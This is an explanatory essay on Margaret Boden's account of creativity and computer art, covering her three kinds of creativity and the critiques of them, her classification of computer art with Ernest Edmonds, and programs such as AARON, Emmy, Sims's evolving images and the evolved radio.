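# Margaret Boden on creativity, computer art and whether computers can create

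## What did Boden mean by creativity?

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who wanted to know how people think new thoughts, and whether computers could help to explain it. Her account of creativity shaped computational creativity, the field in which researchers build and study programs whose behaviour people would call creative. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she took degrees in medicine and philosophy at Cambridge, taught philosophy at Birmingham, studied psychology at Harvard and joined Sussex in 1965. There she became the founding dean of a school that brought philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists together. She died on 18 July 2025, according to a colleague's account in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*.

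Boden first set out her theory of creativity at book length in *The Creative Mind* (1990), which she revised in 2004. In 2009 she published a paper on computer models of creativity and another, with the artist Ernest Edmonds, on generative art, which is produced at least partly by a process that the artist starts but does not directly control. *Creativity and Art* (2010) collects her essays on art, and *From Fingers to Digits* (2019), written with Edmonds, is about computer art.

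Boden defined creativity as an ability to produce new ideas or artefacts that are also surprising and valuable. She meant this definition to be broad. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the essay that opens the revised *Creative Mind*, Boden (2004) counted jokes and recipes among the ideas, and vacuum cleaners and origami among the artefacts. She thought creativity was an aspect of ordinary intelligence, drawing on memory, perception and self-criticism, not a special faculty that only a few gifted people have.

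Boden distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who produces it, even if others have already had it. It is H-creative (H for historical) if it is P-creative and, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, so hers is not H-creative, but it would be perverse to deny her any imagination. P-creativity also depends partly on how the idea came about. Boden thought the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been coaxing her towards figures of speech and had brought sleep or knitting into the conversation.

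This is why she thought psychology had to explain P-creativity first. H-creativity depends on facts outside the thinker's head. If a scholar found the knitting image in an older poem that Shakespeare never saw, Shakespeare's line would no longer be H-creative, even though the thinking that produced it would be the same. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) compared this to tennis, where understanding how Wimbledon champions play requires first understanding how an ordinary player gets the ball over the net at the municipal courts.

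She also disliked the question "is that idea creative, yes or no?" and wanted people to ask how creative it is, and in which way. Asking "in which way" points psychologists to a process they could try to describe, while a bare "yes" gives them nothing to work on. She gave another reason in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, a 2010 online discussion that she opened with an essay. Values differ between groups and change over time, and she doubted that anybody could list the meanings of "valuable". Many arguments over whether something is creative are therefore about whether it is valuable.

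### Three kinds of creativity and three kinds of surprise

Combinational creativity means making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as describing sleep as knitting or the heart as a pump. The result is surprising because it was possible but unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. Combining two ideas at random is not enough, because the audience has to be able to find a link between them. In *Macbeth*, sleep mends a worried mind as knitting mends a torn sleeve, and readers need to know that knitting can repair clothes as well as make them to see the link. Shakespeare continues the thought by calling sleep a bath for sore labour and a balm for hurt minds.

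Boden explained exploratory and transformational creativity using another notion, the conceptual space. A conceptual space is a structured style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry, which people normally pick up from their culture. Rules, most of them implicit, define the style much as grammar defines a language, and anything someone produces by following them belongs to it. Conceptual spaces vary greatly in size. Players have made every possible move in noughts and crosses many times, but poets will never run out of possible sonnets.

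Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities inside such a space without changing its rules. Boden compared it to a drive in the country with a good map. A driver who turns off the motorway may find a village she never knew existed, but it was already on the map. The surprise is similarly in discovering that a familiar style had room for the new idea. Boden did not consider exploration a lesser achievement. She argued that it makes up most of what professional artists and scientists do, including most of what Mozart did.

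Transformational creativity changes or drops a rule of the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The surprise here is astonishment at an idea that seems as if it could not have occurred to anyone. Boden's favourite example was the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé's work on the structure of benzene. The old rule held that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, which made a ring-shaped molecule impossible rather than just unlikely. Kekulé changed "open string" to "closed ring" and left most of the surrounding chemistry alone. This gave him a structure for benzene, but the larger gain, as Boden (1994) explained in *Creativity*, was a new space to explore. It included the many derivatives of benzene, as well as rings with fewer atoms or with elements other than carbon. The ring was impossible only under the old rules, which Kekulé's mind evidently had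 the means to alter.

Rules also differ in depth. Boden's example was a grammar of shapes, written by two researchers, that generates Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses and new designs in the same style. The grammar settles the fireplace early, and many later choices depend on it. It settles the balconies near the end, when they can no longer affect the overall plan. Changing the balcony rules would therefore be superficial, while changing the fireplace rules would affect the whole house. Boden thought that the more fundamental the altered rule, the greater the shock, and the longer people may need to see any value in the result.

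Pairing each kind of creativity with a kind of surprise has a weakness, however. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) pointed out that surprise is an emotion in whoever receives the idea, not a property of the system that creates it. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, would not be surprised by a ring of carbon atoms. Surprise can still be evidence of the kind of creativity at work, but only in a person who already knows the conceptual space. Boden's 2009 definition of creativity mentions novelty and value but not surprise.

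### Two projects for the computer

Boden saw two goals for work on computers and creativity. One was to understand human creativity, which she said interested her most. The other was to build machines that at least appear to be creative. She often put "creativity" in quotation marks when she wrote about machines, and she set aside the question of whether machine creativity was real.

Computers are especially useful for the psychological project because their rules must be stated precisely. A historian of architecture had called the unity of the Prairie Houses "occult". The shape grammar instead described it in a list of steps, and anyone could check whether the steps produced houses that looked right. Boden cautioned that a program that generates the right designs shows only one way a mind could do it. Whether people's minds do it that way is a separate question that is often hard to answer.

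The programs' failures were also informative, because they showed how much people rely on memory to combine ideas, which a psychologist could easily have overlooked. By 2009 programs such as the drawing program AARON were exploring a style well enough for galleries to exhibit the results, while the best model of combination that Boden could point to was JAPE, which made punning riddles. Combination was harder for programs than exploration, contrary to what most people would have guessed. The systems of that time could easily put two ideas side by side, but they struggled to pick out the pairs worth having because they lacked the knowledge of the world that any adult has. People find combination the easiest of the three kinds because association comes naturally to human memory.

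### Where does exploring end and transforming begin?

Boden sometimes grouped exploration and transformation together. In her 1994 summary of the book, online since 2010 as *Précis of The creative mind*, she split creativity into two broad types: novel combinations, which are merely improbable, and a deeper type that covered the mapping, exploration and transformation of conceptual spaces. Critics later attacked the distinction between exploration and transformation, both of which fall within the deeper type.

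Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, was among the first to attack it. Bundy (1994), in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, gave two counterexamples. A group at Argonne National Laboratory had settled open conjectures in mathematics with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs by applying fixed rules of inference. The program changed no rules, yet people would usually call a human mathematician who found such a proof creative. Conversely, anybody can change the rules of a space by deleting an axiom from group theory, but this will normally earn no credit for creativity. Bundy's more general point was that rules can generate other sets of rules, so transforming a space is just producing a new item from a space one level up.

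He illustrated this with rugby in the 2010 discussion. The rules of the game are a conceptual space, and a team that finds a new tactic within them is exploring it. The International Rugby Board keeps changing the rules, perhaps to speed up play after a ruck or to punish dangerous scrummaging, and each change transforms the space. But the Board is also exploring, because it searches through possible sets of rules for one that keeps the game attractive and safe.

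Wiggins had already given the idea a formal version in 2006. He started from a universe, U, that contains every possible concept, and kept apart three sets of rules:

- R settles what belongs. It picks out from U the conceptual space, C.
- T settles how a particular creator searches.
- E settles how to value whatever turns up.

Boden had tended not to distinguish R from T. Wiggins separated them with the example of an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale in the style of Bach at first sight, and a student who struggles with the same exercise. The organist and the student share R but differ in T.

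A valuable idea, c, that nobody has had yet may lie inside the space C, where the existing technique T can reach it with great difficulty. It may lie inside C but out of reach of T, so that the creator needs a new technique but not a new space. Or it may lie outside C, so that somebody has to change the rules R that define the space. Boden ranked changing R highest. Wiggins replied that the new space might be only C plus c, which is hardly a greater achievement than a brilliant find inside the old one. An onlooker often could not tell the three cases apart, and Wiggins concluded that the boundary, as Boden had drawn it, was "ill-defined".

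He still saw a boundary. A community agrees on R, while T belongs to the individual, so a change to R affects everyone if it catches on. Kekulé's ring fits this well. Chemists still judged theories by whether they explained the data, so E did not change, and the ring explained the data better than the string had.

The last step formalizes Bundy's idea. If R and T are written in some language, then that language contains all the possible rule sets, just as U contains all the possible concepts. One can search it in the same way, using higher-level rules for which rule sets are well formed, how to look through them and which to prefer. Transforming the lower-level rules is therefore a way of exploring the space of rule sets. By Wiggins's minimum standard, a change of rules is valuable if it lets in at least one new concept that is acceptable under the old E.

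His scheme also allows for a drift from one to the other. A creator's technique may produce something that R excludes, and if the audience likes it, the community can widen R to include it. Another contributor to the 2010 discussion gave an example from rugby itself, in which players lifted a team-mate in the lineout and the rules later allowed it.

Boden answered Wiggins in a parenthesis in 2009, writing that exploration alters none of the initial rules of the space, while transformation alters some. There may well be rules for changing rules, and these may stay fixed while they are applied, but the underlying style has still changed. This seems right as a reply to the claim that there is no real distinction. In the rugby case too, a player with a clever new tactic has not done what the Board does, even if both are searching for something. But it is an odd reply to Wiggins, who had defended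 a distinction of his own.

A few paragraphs later she conceded that the line is not clear-cut, for a different reason. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before. If every such change counted as transformation, an amateur painter who slightly adjusted what her teacher taught her would be transforming a style. Boden preferred to count superficial "tweaking" as exploration, and accepted that someone must then judge, case by case, whether a change is superficial or fundamental. This is hard to reconcile with the parenthesis, where exploration changed no rules at all. But she had already described a small change of rule as tweaking in the 1994 lecture, where her example was an imagined Palladian villa with semicircular window bays, which Palladio never used.

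In her 2010 answer to Bundy, she went a little further and agreed that the distinction is not "sharp" and that her way of describing it might mislead. One could treat all of Western tonal harmony since the Renaissance as a single space that ended only when Schoenberg gave up the home key, or one could say that composers had already transformed the space when they first let a melody change key. She did not much mind which description was used. She cared about comparing each stage carefully with the next, since that shows what was new and may even hint at how the composer got there.

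Later work has made some progress on the question of depth. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) represented a scientific theory as a network in which each rule points to the rules it depends on. They measured a rule's power to transform the theory by counting the rules that depend on it, directly or through a chain. This count puts a number on the difference between the fireplace and the balcony. They proved that the rule with the highest count is always an axiom, a rule that depends on no others. Any rule that depends on an ordinary rule also depends on the rule beneath it, and the rule beneath has the ordinary rule as one more dependent, so its count is higher. Some axioms may still rank below some ordinary rules, and no particular count marks where tweaking stops. Schapiro and colleagues also thought their model best suited to formal subjects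 such as mathematics, so it adds little to what Boden said about painting.

Researchers still use both descriptions. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, separates exploring from transforming by whether the rules stay fixed. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) defines transformation as a change of rules, but adds that it can also be seen as exploration at a higher level. The choice of description matters little for human creators, but Bundy thought it mattered a good deal for computers. A programmer who wants a machine to transform a space normally builds the space of possible rules first, and so does the hard part before the machine starts. Boden agreed that this was the normal case, but thought programs that evolve were one arguable exception, because the space itself may evolve too.

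## What kinds of computer art did Boden and Edmonds distinguish, and who is the creator?

Boden thought that how much credit the programmer deserves depends on the kind of computer art. In *What is generative art?* (2009), Boden and Edmonds sorted computer art into classes and asked whether the same aesthetic standards apply to each, and whether the creativity lies in the same place. Boden had already presented the classification in a talk at Sussex. According to a blog post about the talk, also titled *What is generative art?* (2007), she admitted that many of the categories overlap and that they do not always match common usage. She also argued that digital computers let artists give up some or all control over making a work, which shifts the "locus of creativity".

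### The eleven classes

Four of the eleven classes are very broad. Ele-art involves electrical engineering or electronics, D-art uses digital electronics, and C-art uses a computer at some point in its making. In I-art, the audience's behaviour significantly affects the work, with or without a computer. The table gives the other seven, following Memelink's summary in *Tracing Autonomy & Artistic Significance* (2022). Most of the examples are Boden's, but the LeWitt example is Memelink's and the Burden example comes from a reader's comment under the blog post.

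| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted (CA-art) | The computer helps, but the artist could in principle do without it | David Hockney's Photoshop images |
| Generative (G-art) | A process outside the artist's direct control produces at least part of the work | Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, which other people draw from his written instructions |
| Computer-generated (CG-art) | A program runs by itself, with minimal or zero human interference | The pictures of Harold Cohen's program AARON |
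| Evolutionary (Evo-art) | Random variation and selection change the art-making program itself | Karl Sims's evolving images |
| Computer-based interactive (CI-art) | The audience's behaviour significantly affects a computer-generated work | Richard Brown's *Mimetic Starfish* |
| Robotic (R-art) | The artist builds machines that move or communicate autonomously | Chris Burden's machine for making paper aeroplanes |
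| Virtual-reality (VR-art) | The observer enters a computer-generated world and responds as if it were real | An imaginary piece in which a beech tree appears when the viewer raises an arm |

Boden's own use of these labels varied. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, published the same year, she used "G-art" for cases where the artist writes a program and then stands back, which are CG-art in the joint classification. By 2012 she was calling them computer-generated again. She and Edmonds had also loosened the definition of CG-art, which at first required zero interference from the artist. The revised wording, "minimal or zero", allows the artist to select among the results in each generation of an evolving program.

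"Direct control" is harder to define. A reader of the 2007 blog post objected that he could never predict exactly what a stick of charcoal would do, while the "charcoal" tool in a graphics program was all too predictable. By that measure, an ordinary charcoal drawing is more generative than a digital one. Another reader replied that Boden meant control over a process as it happens, though he granted that no artist ever has complete control. So the difference seems to be one of degree. Someone drawing in charcoal can respond to every mark, whereas Cohen did nothing to AARON until it had finished.

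### Who gets the credit?

In computer-assisted art, the creator is clearly the human artist. In her foreword to McCormack and d'Inverno's *Computers and Creativity* (2012), Boden discussed Hockney's exhibition at the Royal Academy in London, for which he had used Photoshop and an iPad app called Brushes. She was pleased that such a famous painter had used computers so publicly, but feared that people would take his pictures as the model of computer art. Adobe's programmers had been creative when they wrote Photoshop, but Hockney made all the aesthetic judgements. Their code had no particular connection with his pictures, and other people had used it to make images in many styles.

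In computer-generated art, by contrast, somebody has written the program to make this kind of work, so the program has to be "aesthetically motivated, not just technically effective". Boden thought this made people especially likely to credit the program as well as its author. In evolutionary art they might give the program much of the credit, because it produces images or melodies that the artist could neither predict nor imagine. She was describing where people place the credit, and did not say they were right. In her foreword she went no further than calling the computer a partner, "or perhaps a quasi-partner".

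More than one person may also deserve credit for the human contribution. In her 2007 essay *Authenticity and Computer Art*, Boden pointed out that the programmer is not always the person with the artistic vision. For instance, Stephen Todd of IBM wrote the code for the sculptor William Latham's evolutionary art.

Interactive programs are not usually meant to be creative, or even to look creative. Boden credited such work to the programmer, the participants or both, and thought much of its aesthetic interest lay in the interaction. Brown's starfish is a projected image that seems to be trapped inside a marble table. It moves in response to people's movements and sounds, and freezes like a frightened animal if someone shouts or thumps the table. In Edmonds's account of interactive art, the audience changes the artwork, and engaging with it becomes part of the work.

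The audience's share of the credit depends on whether they know what they are doing. In *Skills and the Appreciation of Computer Art* (2014), Boden distinguished causing a change in an artwork from deliberately bringing it about. A viewer's breathing or body heat may alter an image without the viewer noticing. The artist Roy Ascott, who had argued for participatory art since the 1960s, wanted his audiences to be co-creators. Edmonds shared that aim, but his works respond after long delays and follow rules that are not obvious. Boden therefore judged that his audiences feel much less in control than Ascott's.

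This makes Edmonds's position slightly awkward. If a visitor's movement changes the picture half a minute later, by a rule the visitor cannot guess, the visitor contributes much as the weather does to a work driven by weather data. That does not make the work worse. Boden found no consensus on which kind of interaction is aesthetically better, and in 2007 curators in Washington, D.C., showed one of Edmonds's interactive programs alongside paintings by Mark Rothko, Clyfford Still and Kenneth Noland.

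A sociologist who reviewed *Creativity and Art* for the New Art Examiner in 2015 gave the participants more credit than Boden did, treating the human interaction as the foundation of the creativity and the computers as "props". This view fits Ascott's work better than Edmonds's, where the artist's hidden rules determine most of what happens.

### AARON

Boden's main example of computer-generated art was Cohen's program AARON. Cohen had represented Britain as a painter at the 1966 Venice Biennale, and began working with computers a few years later. He told Boden (1996), in *Artificial Genius*, that he first imagined the program as an assistant that would carry out his ideas. Unusually for a computer artist, he also hoped to understand his own creativity better. In *What is an Image?*, Cohen described art-making as based on rules, some of them tied to basic processes of perception and thought.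 AARON applied such rules to produce large numbers of "freehand" drawings.

AARON's drawings became more realistic over the years, and then Cohen added colour. One version painted its own drawings with rounded pads of half a dozen sizes, and later versions made subtly multicoloured prints. Cohen adjusted nothing while the program ran. By 2009 he was calling himself a first-class colourist but AARON a "world-class" one, and he admitted that it used colour schemes he would not have had the courage to try. Boden concluded that AARON was presumably H-creative (historically new). Her evidence was Cohen's opinion, though he was well placed to judge.

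Boden classed AARON's creativity as exploratory, because the program did not change the rules of its style. Cohen rewrote the program to move it from line drawings to colour, so any transformation of the style was his.

Boden also used AARON to answer people who say that a computer cannot be creative because it does only what its program tells it to do. She agreed that a computer can do only what its program *enables* it to do. But she argued that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs, and no prints from AARON that surpassed Cohen's own work. She compared AARON with Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s, which learned to beat him.

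This is evidence against the idea that a programmer must have foreseen the results. It is weaker evidence that the program deserves the credit, because bugs are also unforeseen and people don't usually admire them. A sceptic could accept everything Boden said about AARON's colours and still argue that they were surprising consequences of rules Cohen wrote.

Cohen's own view was closer to the sceptic's. McCormack and d'Inverno report that he was reluctant to call AARON independently creative and regarded it as an extension of his own artistic process. He also chose which of its many pictures to show. Boden acknowledged in her foreword that the works escaped human selection only "occasionally". If a creative idea has to be valuable as well as new, a person was still making much of the judgement of value.

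In a talk titled *The Art of Self-Assembly*, Cohen said he had always aimed for autonomy rather than creativity. He would not have known how to make a program creative, but he could keep giving it more of the decisions. Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) described two opposing intuitions about autonomy, which she thought could be reconciled. One is that an agent is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does, and the other is that an agent following a plan fixed in advance is a mere puppet. A program left to run alone is therefore not necessarily autonomous in every sense that matters. AARON, running by itself on Cohen's rules, rates high by the first intuition and low by the second, while the reverse tends to be true of interactive art.

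### Why do audiences resist computer art?

David Cope's music program Emmy (from EMI, Experiments in Musical Intelligence) composed in the styles of Bach, Chopin, Mahler, Scott Joplin and others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought traditional AI techniques could not compose music of human quality, but he changed his mind after playing some of Emmy's "Chopin" mazurkas. Cope used to mix Emmy's pieces with real ones and ask listeners which was which. *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2016) reports that most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly better, although nobody had studied this formally.

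The resistance to Emmy had more to do with where the music came from than how it sounded. Some people refused to listen once they knew its origin. Others enjoyed it but valued it less because they regarded it as computer output, which anyone could reproduce without limit. In 2005, by Boden's account, Cope destroyed the database of musical features that he had spent 25 years building, which made Emmy's output finite, like that of a dead composer. The interview *David Cope and Emily* (2010) puts the end about a year earlier and says that Cope limited Emmy's work to 11,000 chosen pieces. He had come to think that mortality was partly what made a composer affecting. Destroying the database could help with the complaint about endless supply, but not with the objection that the composer was not human.

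Boden analysed this second complaint in her essay on authenticity. She wrote that calling something authentic implies that it comes from an agent whose honesty, and perhaps competence, people can trust. Many people reject computer art in principle because they think it inevitably lacks such an origin. *Ten Questions Concerning Generative Computer Art* (2012) reports a version of this view developed by the philosopher Anthony O'Hear. He argued that art in the full sense communicates something drawn from experience that artist and audience share, so no machine, however sophisticated, can originate it. His argument is strongest when the program is considered the artist, but much weaker when AARON's pictures are considered Cohen's work, because Cohen had human experience to draw on.

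In her 2014 paper, Boden gave a more practical reason. People enjoy art partly by recognising the skill in it, and they can do this with paintings because almost everyone has held a paintbrush, "if only at the kitchen table". Many of Hockney's visitors had also used Photoshop. Few people can write programs, so they miss this part of the pleasure. They can see that AARON's pictures became better at showing depth, for example, but not which problems Cohen had to solve in the code. In Boden's imaginary virtual-reality piece, the viewer would see the same tree whether the artist had written an advanced vision program to detect the raised arm or simply provided an electronic glove. With robots, it can be hard to tell whether the piece is working at all. The reader who mentioned Burden's aeroplane factory had found men in white lab coats poking around in it, and learned only later that it was broken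 and the men weren't performing.

She suggested that galleries show visitors how an evolving program works, perhaps by displaying a few lines of code with the images that different mutations produce. She also recognized that artists might not cooperate, because an explanation could make their skill less mysterious or help other people copy it. Viewers who know nothing about code can still find a work beautiful or arresting, so her argument better explains why they might enjoy it less fully than why some people reject computer art outright, as did those who refused to listen to Emmy for reasons other than being unable to read the program.

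### Is this the right way to sort computer art?

Boden and Edmonds opened *From Fingers to Digits* with the same classification, then discussed the art world and ended with conversations with computer artists. A reviewer in the journal *Leonardo* praised Edmonds's interviews but called the acronyms "head-spinning" and wished for diagrams instead. The reviewer also thought Boden focused too narrowly on artists she admired, especially Cohen, while making sweeping statements about the history of art. The complaint about Cohen matters here because he was an established painter who wrote his own program over several decades, which is hardly typical of computer artists.

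The artist and theorist Philip Galanter classified art differently. His 2003 definition of generative art covers any art in which the artist sets a system going "with some degree of autonomy", whether the system is a computer program, a machine or a set of rules in ordinary language. Galanter (2012) observed in *Generative Art after Computers* that theorists mostly accept that generative art need not be digital, although in popular use the term often means a kind of computer art. Boden and Edmonds's G-art is nearly as broad as his category, but most of their other classes depend on a particular technology. Galanter instead ranked systems from highly ordered to highly disordered, and thought the most interesting lay in between. His scheme is better for comparing a work by LeWitt with one by AARON, but it is little help in deciding who made either of them.

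Memelink and van der Heide (2023), in *Tracing autonomy & artistic significance*, objected that both schemes describe the means of production without weighing what each part contributes. But they valued Boden and Edmonds's idea that the artist, the program, the installation and the audience's behaviour all belong to a single "art system". Memelink had examined eight works in her earlier thesis, assessing how independently each part operated and how much it mattered to the whole. The generative part was often not the most autonomous one, which suggests that the class a work belongs to is not enough to decide who or what deserves credit for it.

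### Prompted image generators

Systems such as DALL-E and Midjourney, which produce a picture from a written description, are hard to place in the classification. Once the user has typed the prompt, the program runs without interference, so the picture meets the definition of computer-generated art. But the user has normally bought or borrowed the software, and its makers did not have this picture in mind, any more than Adobe's programmers had Hockney's. Boden's contrast between Hockney and Cohen relied on two features of Cohen's program, that it ran alone and that it existed to make his kind of art, and image generators have only the first.

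The February 2025 essay *Autonomous Artists, Agency, and Intent* revived Cohen's own test. Cohen argued that making art involves feedback, and that if all the feedback has to come through the human user, the computer is "a tool in no essential way different from any other tool". By this test, someone who studies each picture, rewrites the prompt and tries again is making computer-assisted art. The case is different if the system inspects and revises its own pictures. The essay describes AARON as an early example of the AI agents that now plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

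A person who types one line and keeps the first result is harder to classify. The picture is closer to computer-generated art, but the person has a weaker claim to it than Cohen had to AARON's pictures, because they neither wrote the program nor decided much about the image. In 2012, *Ten Questions* proposed a continuum on which the machine's share of the creative agency grows as the artist's control and intention shrink. This suits image generators better than a choice between two classes, since the same software can be near either end depending on how it is used.

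## Can an evolving program produce something its maker did not put there?

Boden's best candidates for transformational creativity in a computer were evolving programs. A computer cannot go beyond its program, but Boden pointed out that the program may include rules for changing itself. Genetic algorithms are rules of this kind that alter a program at random, much as mutation and interbreeding alter genes, and the best variants become the parents of the next generation.

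### How to breed a picture

Karl Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, described one of the first systems to do this with images. Each picture has a "genotype", a formula written in the programming language Lisp. The formula takes the x and y coordinates of a point on the screen and gives that point's colour, so calculating it for every point produces the whole picture. The formula can include arithmetic, sines and cosines, random noise, and image-processing operations such as blurring.

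The program starts by making a set of simple random formulas and showing their pictures in a grid. A person picks one or two. The program then copies the chosen formulas with random changes and shows the offspring, and the person picks again. Sims used populations of 20 to 40, though Boden described people choosing from 12 at a time. Interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Sims relied on human choice because it is hard to measure automatically whether a picture looks good. Many other evolving programs use a fitness function, a rule that scores each variant and decides which ones breed.

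Some of the random changes are small. A number in the formula may shift slightly, or one function may replace another, so that the absolute value of x becomes the cosine of x. Other changes alter the structure, by making the whole formula part of a larger one or copying a piece of it to another place. The program can also combine two parent formulas. One method mixes them only where their structures match, while another can insert any piece of one parent anywhere in the other. For one pair of short formulas, Sims counted 4 possible children by the first method and 61 by the second.

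Users don't have to understand the formulas, and Sims found that they usually gave up trying. Only the formula needs to be saved. One picture in his paper is "extinct" because he bred it before the program could save formulas properly.

Sims also bred three-dimensional plants by a simpler method. Twenty-one numbers control how each plant branches and grows, and mutation changes only their values, so no new rule of growth can appear however many generations pass. But a mutating formula can gain a new term, which later mutations can then vary. Sims adopted formulas because he wanted to escape a fixed space of possible results.

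### Sims and Latham

Boden used sentences to explain why nesting one image-making program inside another has such drastic effects. "The cat sat on the mat" can change into "The cats sat on the mat" or "The dog sat on the porch" and still clearly resemble the original. But if it combines with a sentence about Aunt Flossie going into hospital, the cat on the mat may become the one that Aunt Flossie gave the speaker last Christmas, before she went into a hospital in the next town. That longer sentence can go inside another, and programs can be nested repeatedly in the same way, so a picture may soon have several levels of structure and look nothing like its parents.

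This convinced Boden that Sims's program transforms images. She was less sure that it transforms styles, because a style is a pattern that an artist keeps up and explores over time. In Sims's system, an unexpected change could complicate the picture at any moment. People who tried to steer the images towards certain colours or shapes soon found unwanted features appearing, and Boden called the program "almost too transformational".

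William Latham's system is much more conservative. Boden explained that his mutations made only minor changes, such as changing a number, and never joined or nested whole programs. According to *The Emergence and Growth of Evolutionary Art* (Lambert, Latham and Fol Leymarie, 2013), he evolved forms by hand between 1983 and 1985, drawing huge trees of shapes that grew from cones, spheres and rings by fixed rules. At IBM he and Stephen Todd turned this method into a program called FormGrow, with operations such as bulging, hollowing and growing horns or tendrils. A second program, Mutator, varied and cross-bred the results while Latham chose the ones he liked.

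Latham admitted that he could not have imagined the resulting forms, yet they are recognisably his because he had put his style into FormGrow's rules before any breeding began. He compared the artist to a gardener, who guides a plant's growth but is not the source of its life. Lambert and colleagues thought the software could go on producing Latham-like images long after his death. Boden took this to mean that the changes were fairly superficial.

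She suggested a compromise in which nesting would be possible but very rare. Small mutations would then explore a style, and an occasional large one might start another. Sims's paper shows that his program already had the necessary controls. He could adjust how often each kind of mutation occurred, and he made mutation rarer in long formulas to keep the pictures fairly stable. Boden's complaint therefore seems to be more about the program's settings than about what nesting can do. Even with the right settings, the program would only have proposed a new style, and Boden thought people would still have to decide whether it was worth having.

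### Could a program evolve an eye?

Boden called these programs only "prima facie" examples of transformation because of an objection from the theorists Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani, who took the comparison with biology seriously. They denied that an evolving program could acquire a fundamentally new capacity, though they accepted that such programs are often unpredictable and that one might evolve a poor computer-vision system into a good one.

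Their favourite example was the first light sensor. Light was always present, but living things could not sense it until a mutation happened to make some organism's body sensitive to it. That step depended on the physics of both the light and the body. In a computer program, the programmer decides in advance what kinds of data can have an effect, so if light is not among them, no amount of mutation will produce a light sensor.

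Boden thought this might be true of pure simulations, but that an experiment by two researchers with Sussex connections had shown that it was not true of all AI. Bird and Layzell (2002) described the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They tried to evolve oscillators, which are circuits whose output swings back and forth at a regular rate. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could wire up ten transistors in different ways by setting electronic switches. A genetic algorithm proposed the wirings, and the computer scored each one by measuring what the real circuit did.

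The target was a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution something to start from. Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become primitive radios that picked up and amplified signals from nearby PCs. The signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second during which the computer took its measurements, long enough to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input resistance that the receiver needed. Layzell had not intended either of them to do these jobs. The radio was a failed oscillator that scored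 well because of a loophole in the fitness function.

Boden added that the result depended on the order in which the switches had been set and on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in nearby. Bird and Layzell reported both effects in other circuits, which did oscillate. Some of these stopped when somebody unplugged the iron. The mistake makes little difference to her argument, since the radio depended on other accidental factors, the PCs and the properties of the board.

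The experiment shows that an artificial system can evolve a new sense. It is less clear that it refutes Pattee and Cariani, because they had said that a new sense requires direct physical interaction with the world, and the circuits had that interaction. Bird and Layzell argued that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, since the programmer has to specify beforehand how the simulated world can affect the simulated body. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sense. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved. By supplying more current whenever the dish responded as he wanted, he trained it in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Cariani had written a paper about Pask's "ear", so he did not think that only living things could acquire new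 senses. His argument was about programs, so the radio does not refute it.

Boden doubted that anyone could confidently set out to evolve a new sensor, even with physical hardware. The researchers had not been trying to make a radio, and she argued that if they had been, they would never have thought of the things that turned out to matter. In another laboratory, some property of the paint on the walls might play the same part. Engineers have mostly continued to avoid the problem. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving robots' sensors, notes that such work often amounts to choosing a combination from a library that the designer has supplied.

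### The Drawbots

In art, the corresponding question is whether a machine can produce work without its maker's style. The British artist Paul Brown had wanted to achieve this since the late 1960s. Art historians can often identify an artist from subtle features of the work that the artist may not be aware of. Boden (2011), in *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art*, called these the "personal signature". Brown sympathised with modernists who wanted to remove the artist's personality from art, and he hoped that writing programs instead of using a brush would remove his. About forty years later, people who knew his work could still recognise it. Brown could not say which features made it recognisable, so they were hard to avoid.

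In 2005 he began a three-year project at Sussex to find out whether evolution could do better. Boden took part, along with the roboticist Phil Husbands and others. In *Memories of Maggie Boden*, Husbands recalled that she gently led the early discussions about whether a mechanical process could make an artwork with no discernible influence from its designer. The project also had a scientific aim. According to the Methods Network's *The Drawbots Project*, its key question was how simple a robot could be and still behave in a way people might call creative.

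If Brown designed a drawing machine himself, Boden argued, he would have to specify its behaviour in detail, and those details might carry his signature. Evolving the robots would leave many of the details to random mutation. She also saw a reason to use robots rather than graphics programs, which is that accidents in the physical world can affect a robot. In the 1970s the legs of a moving sculpture by Darrell Viner scratched the floor of the Royal Academy, and Viner liked the pattern so much that he later made art from simulated versions of it. The evolved radio was an even more encouraging precedent, and Jon Bird was now on the Drawbots team.

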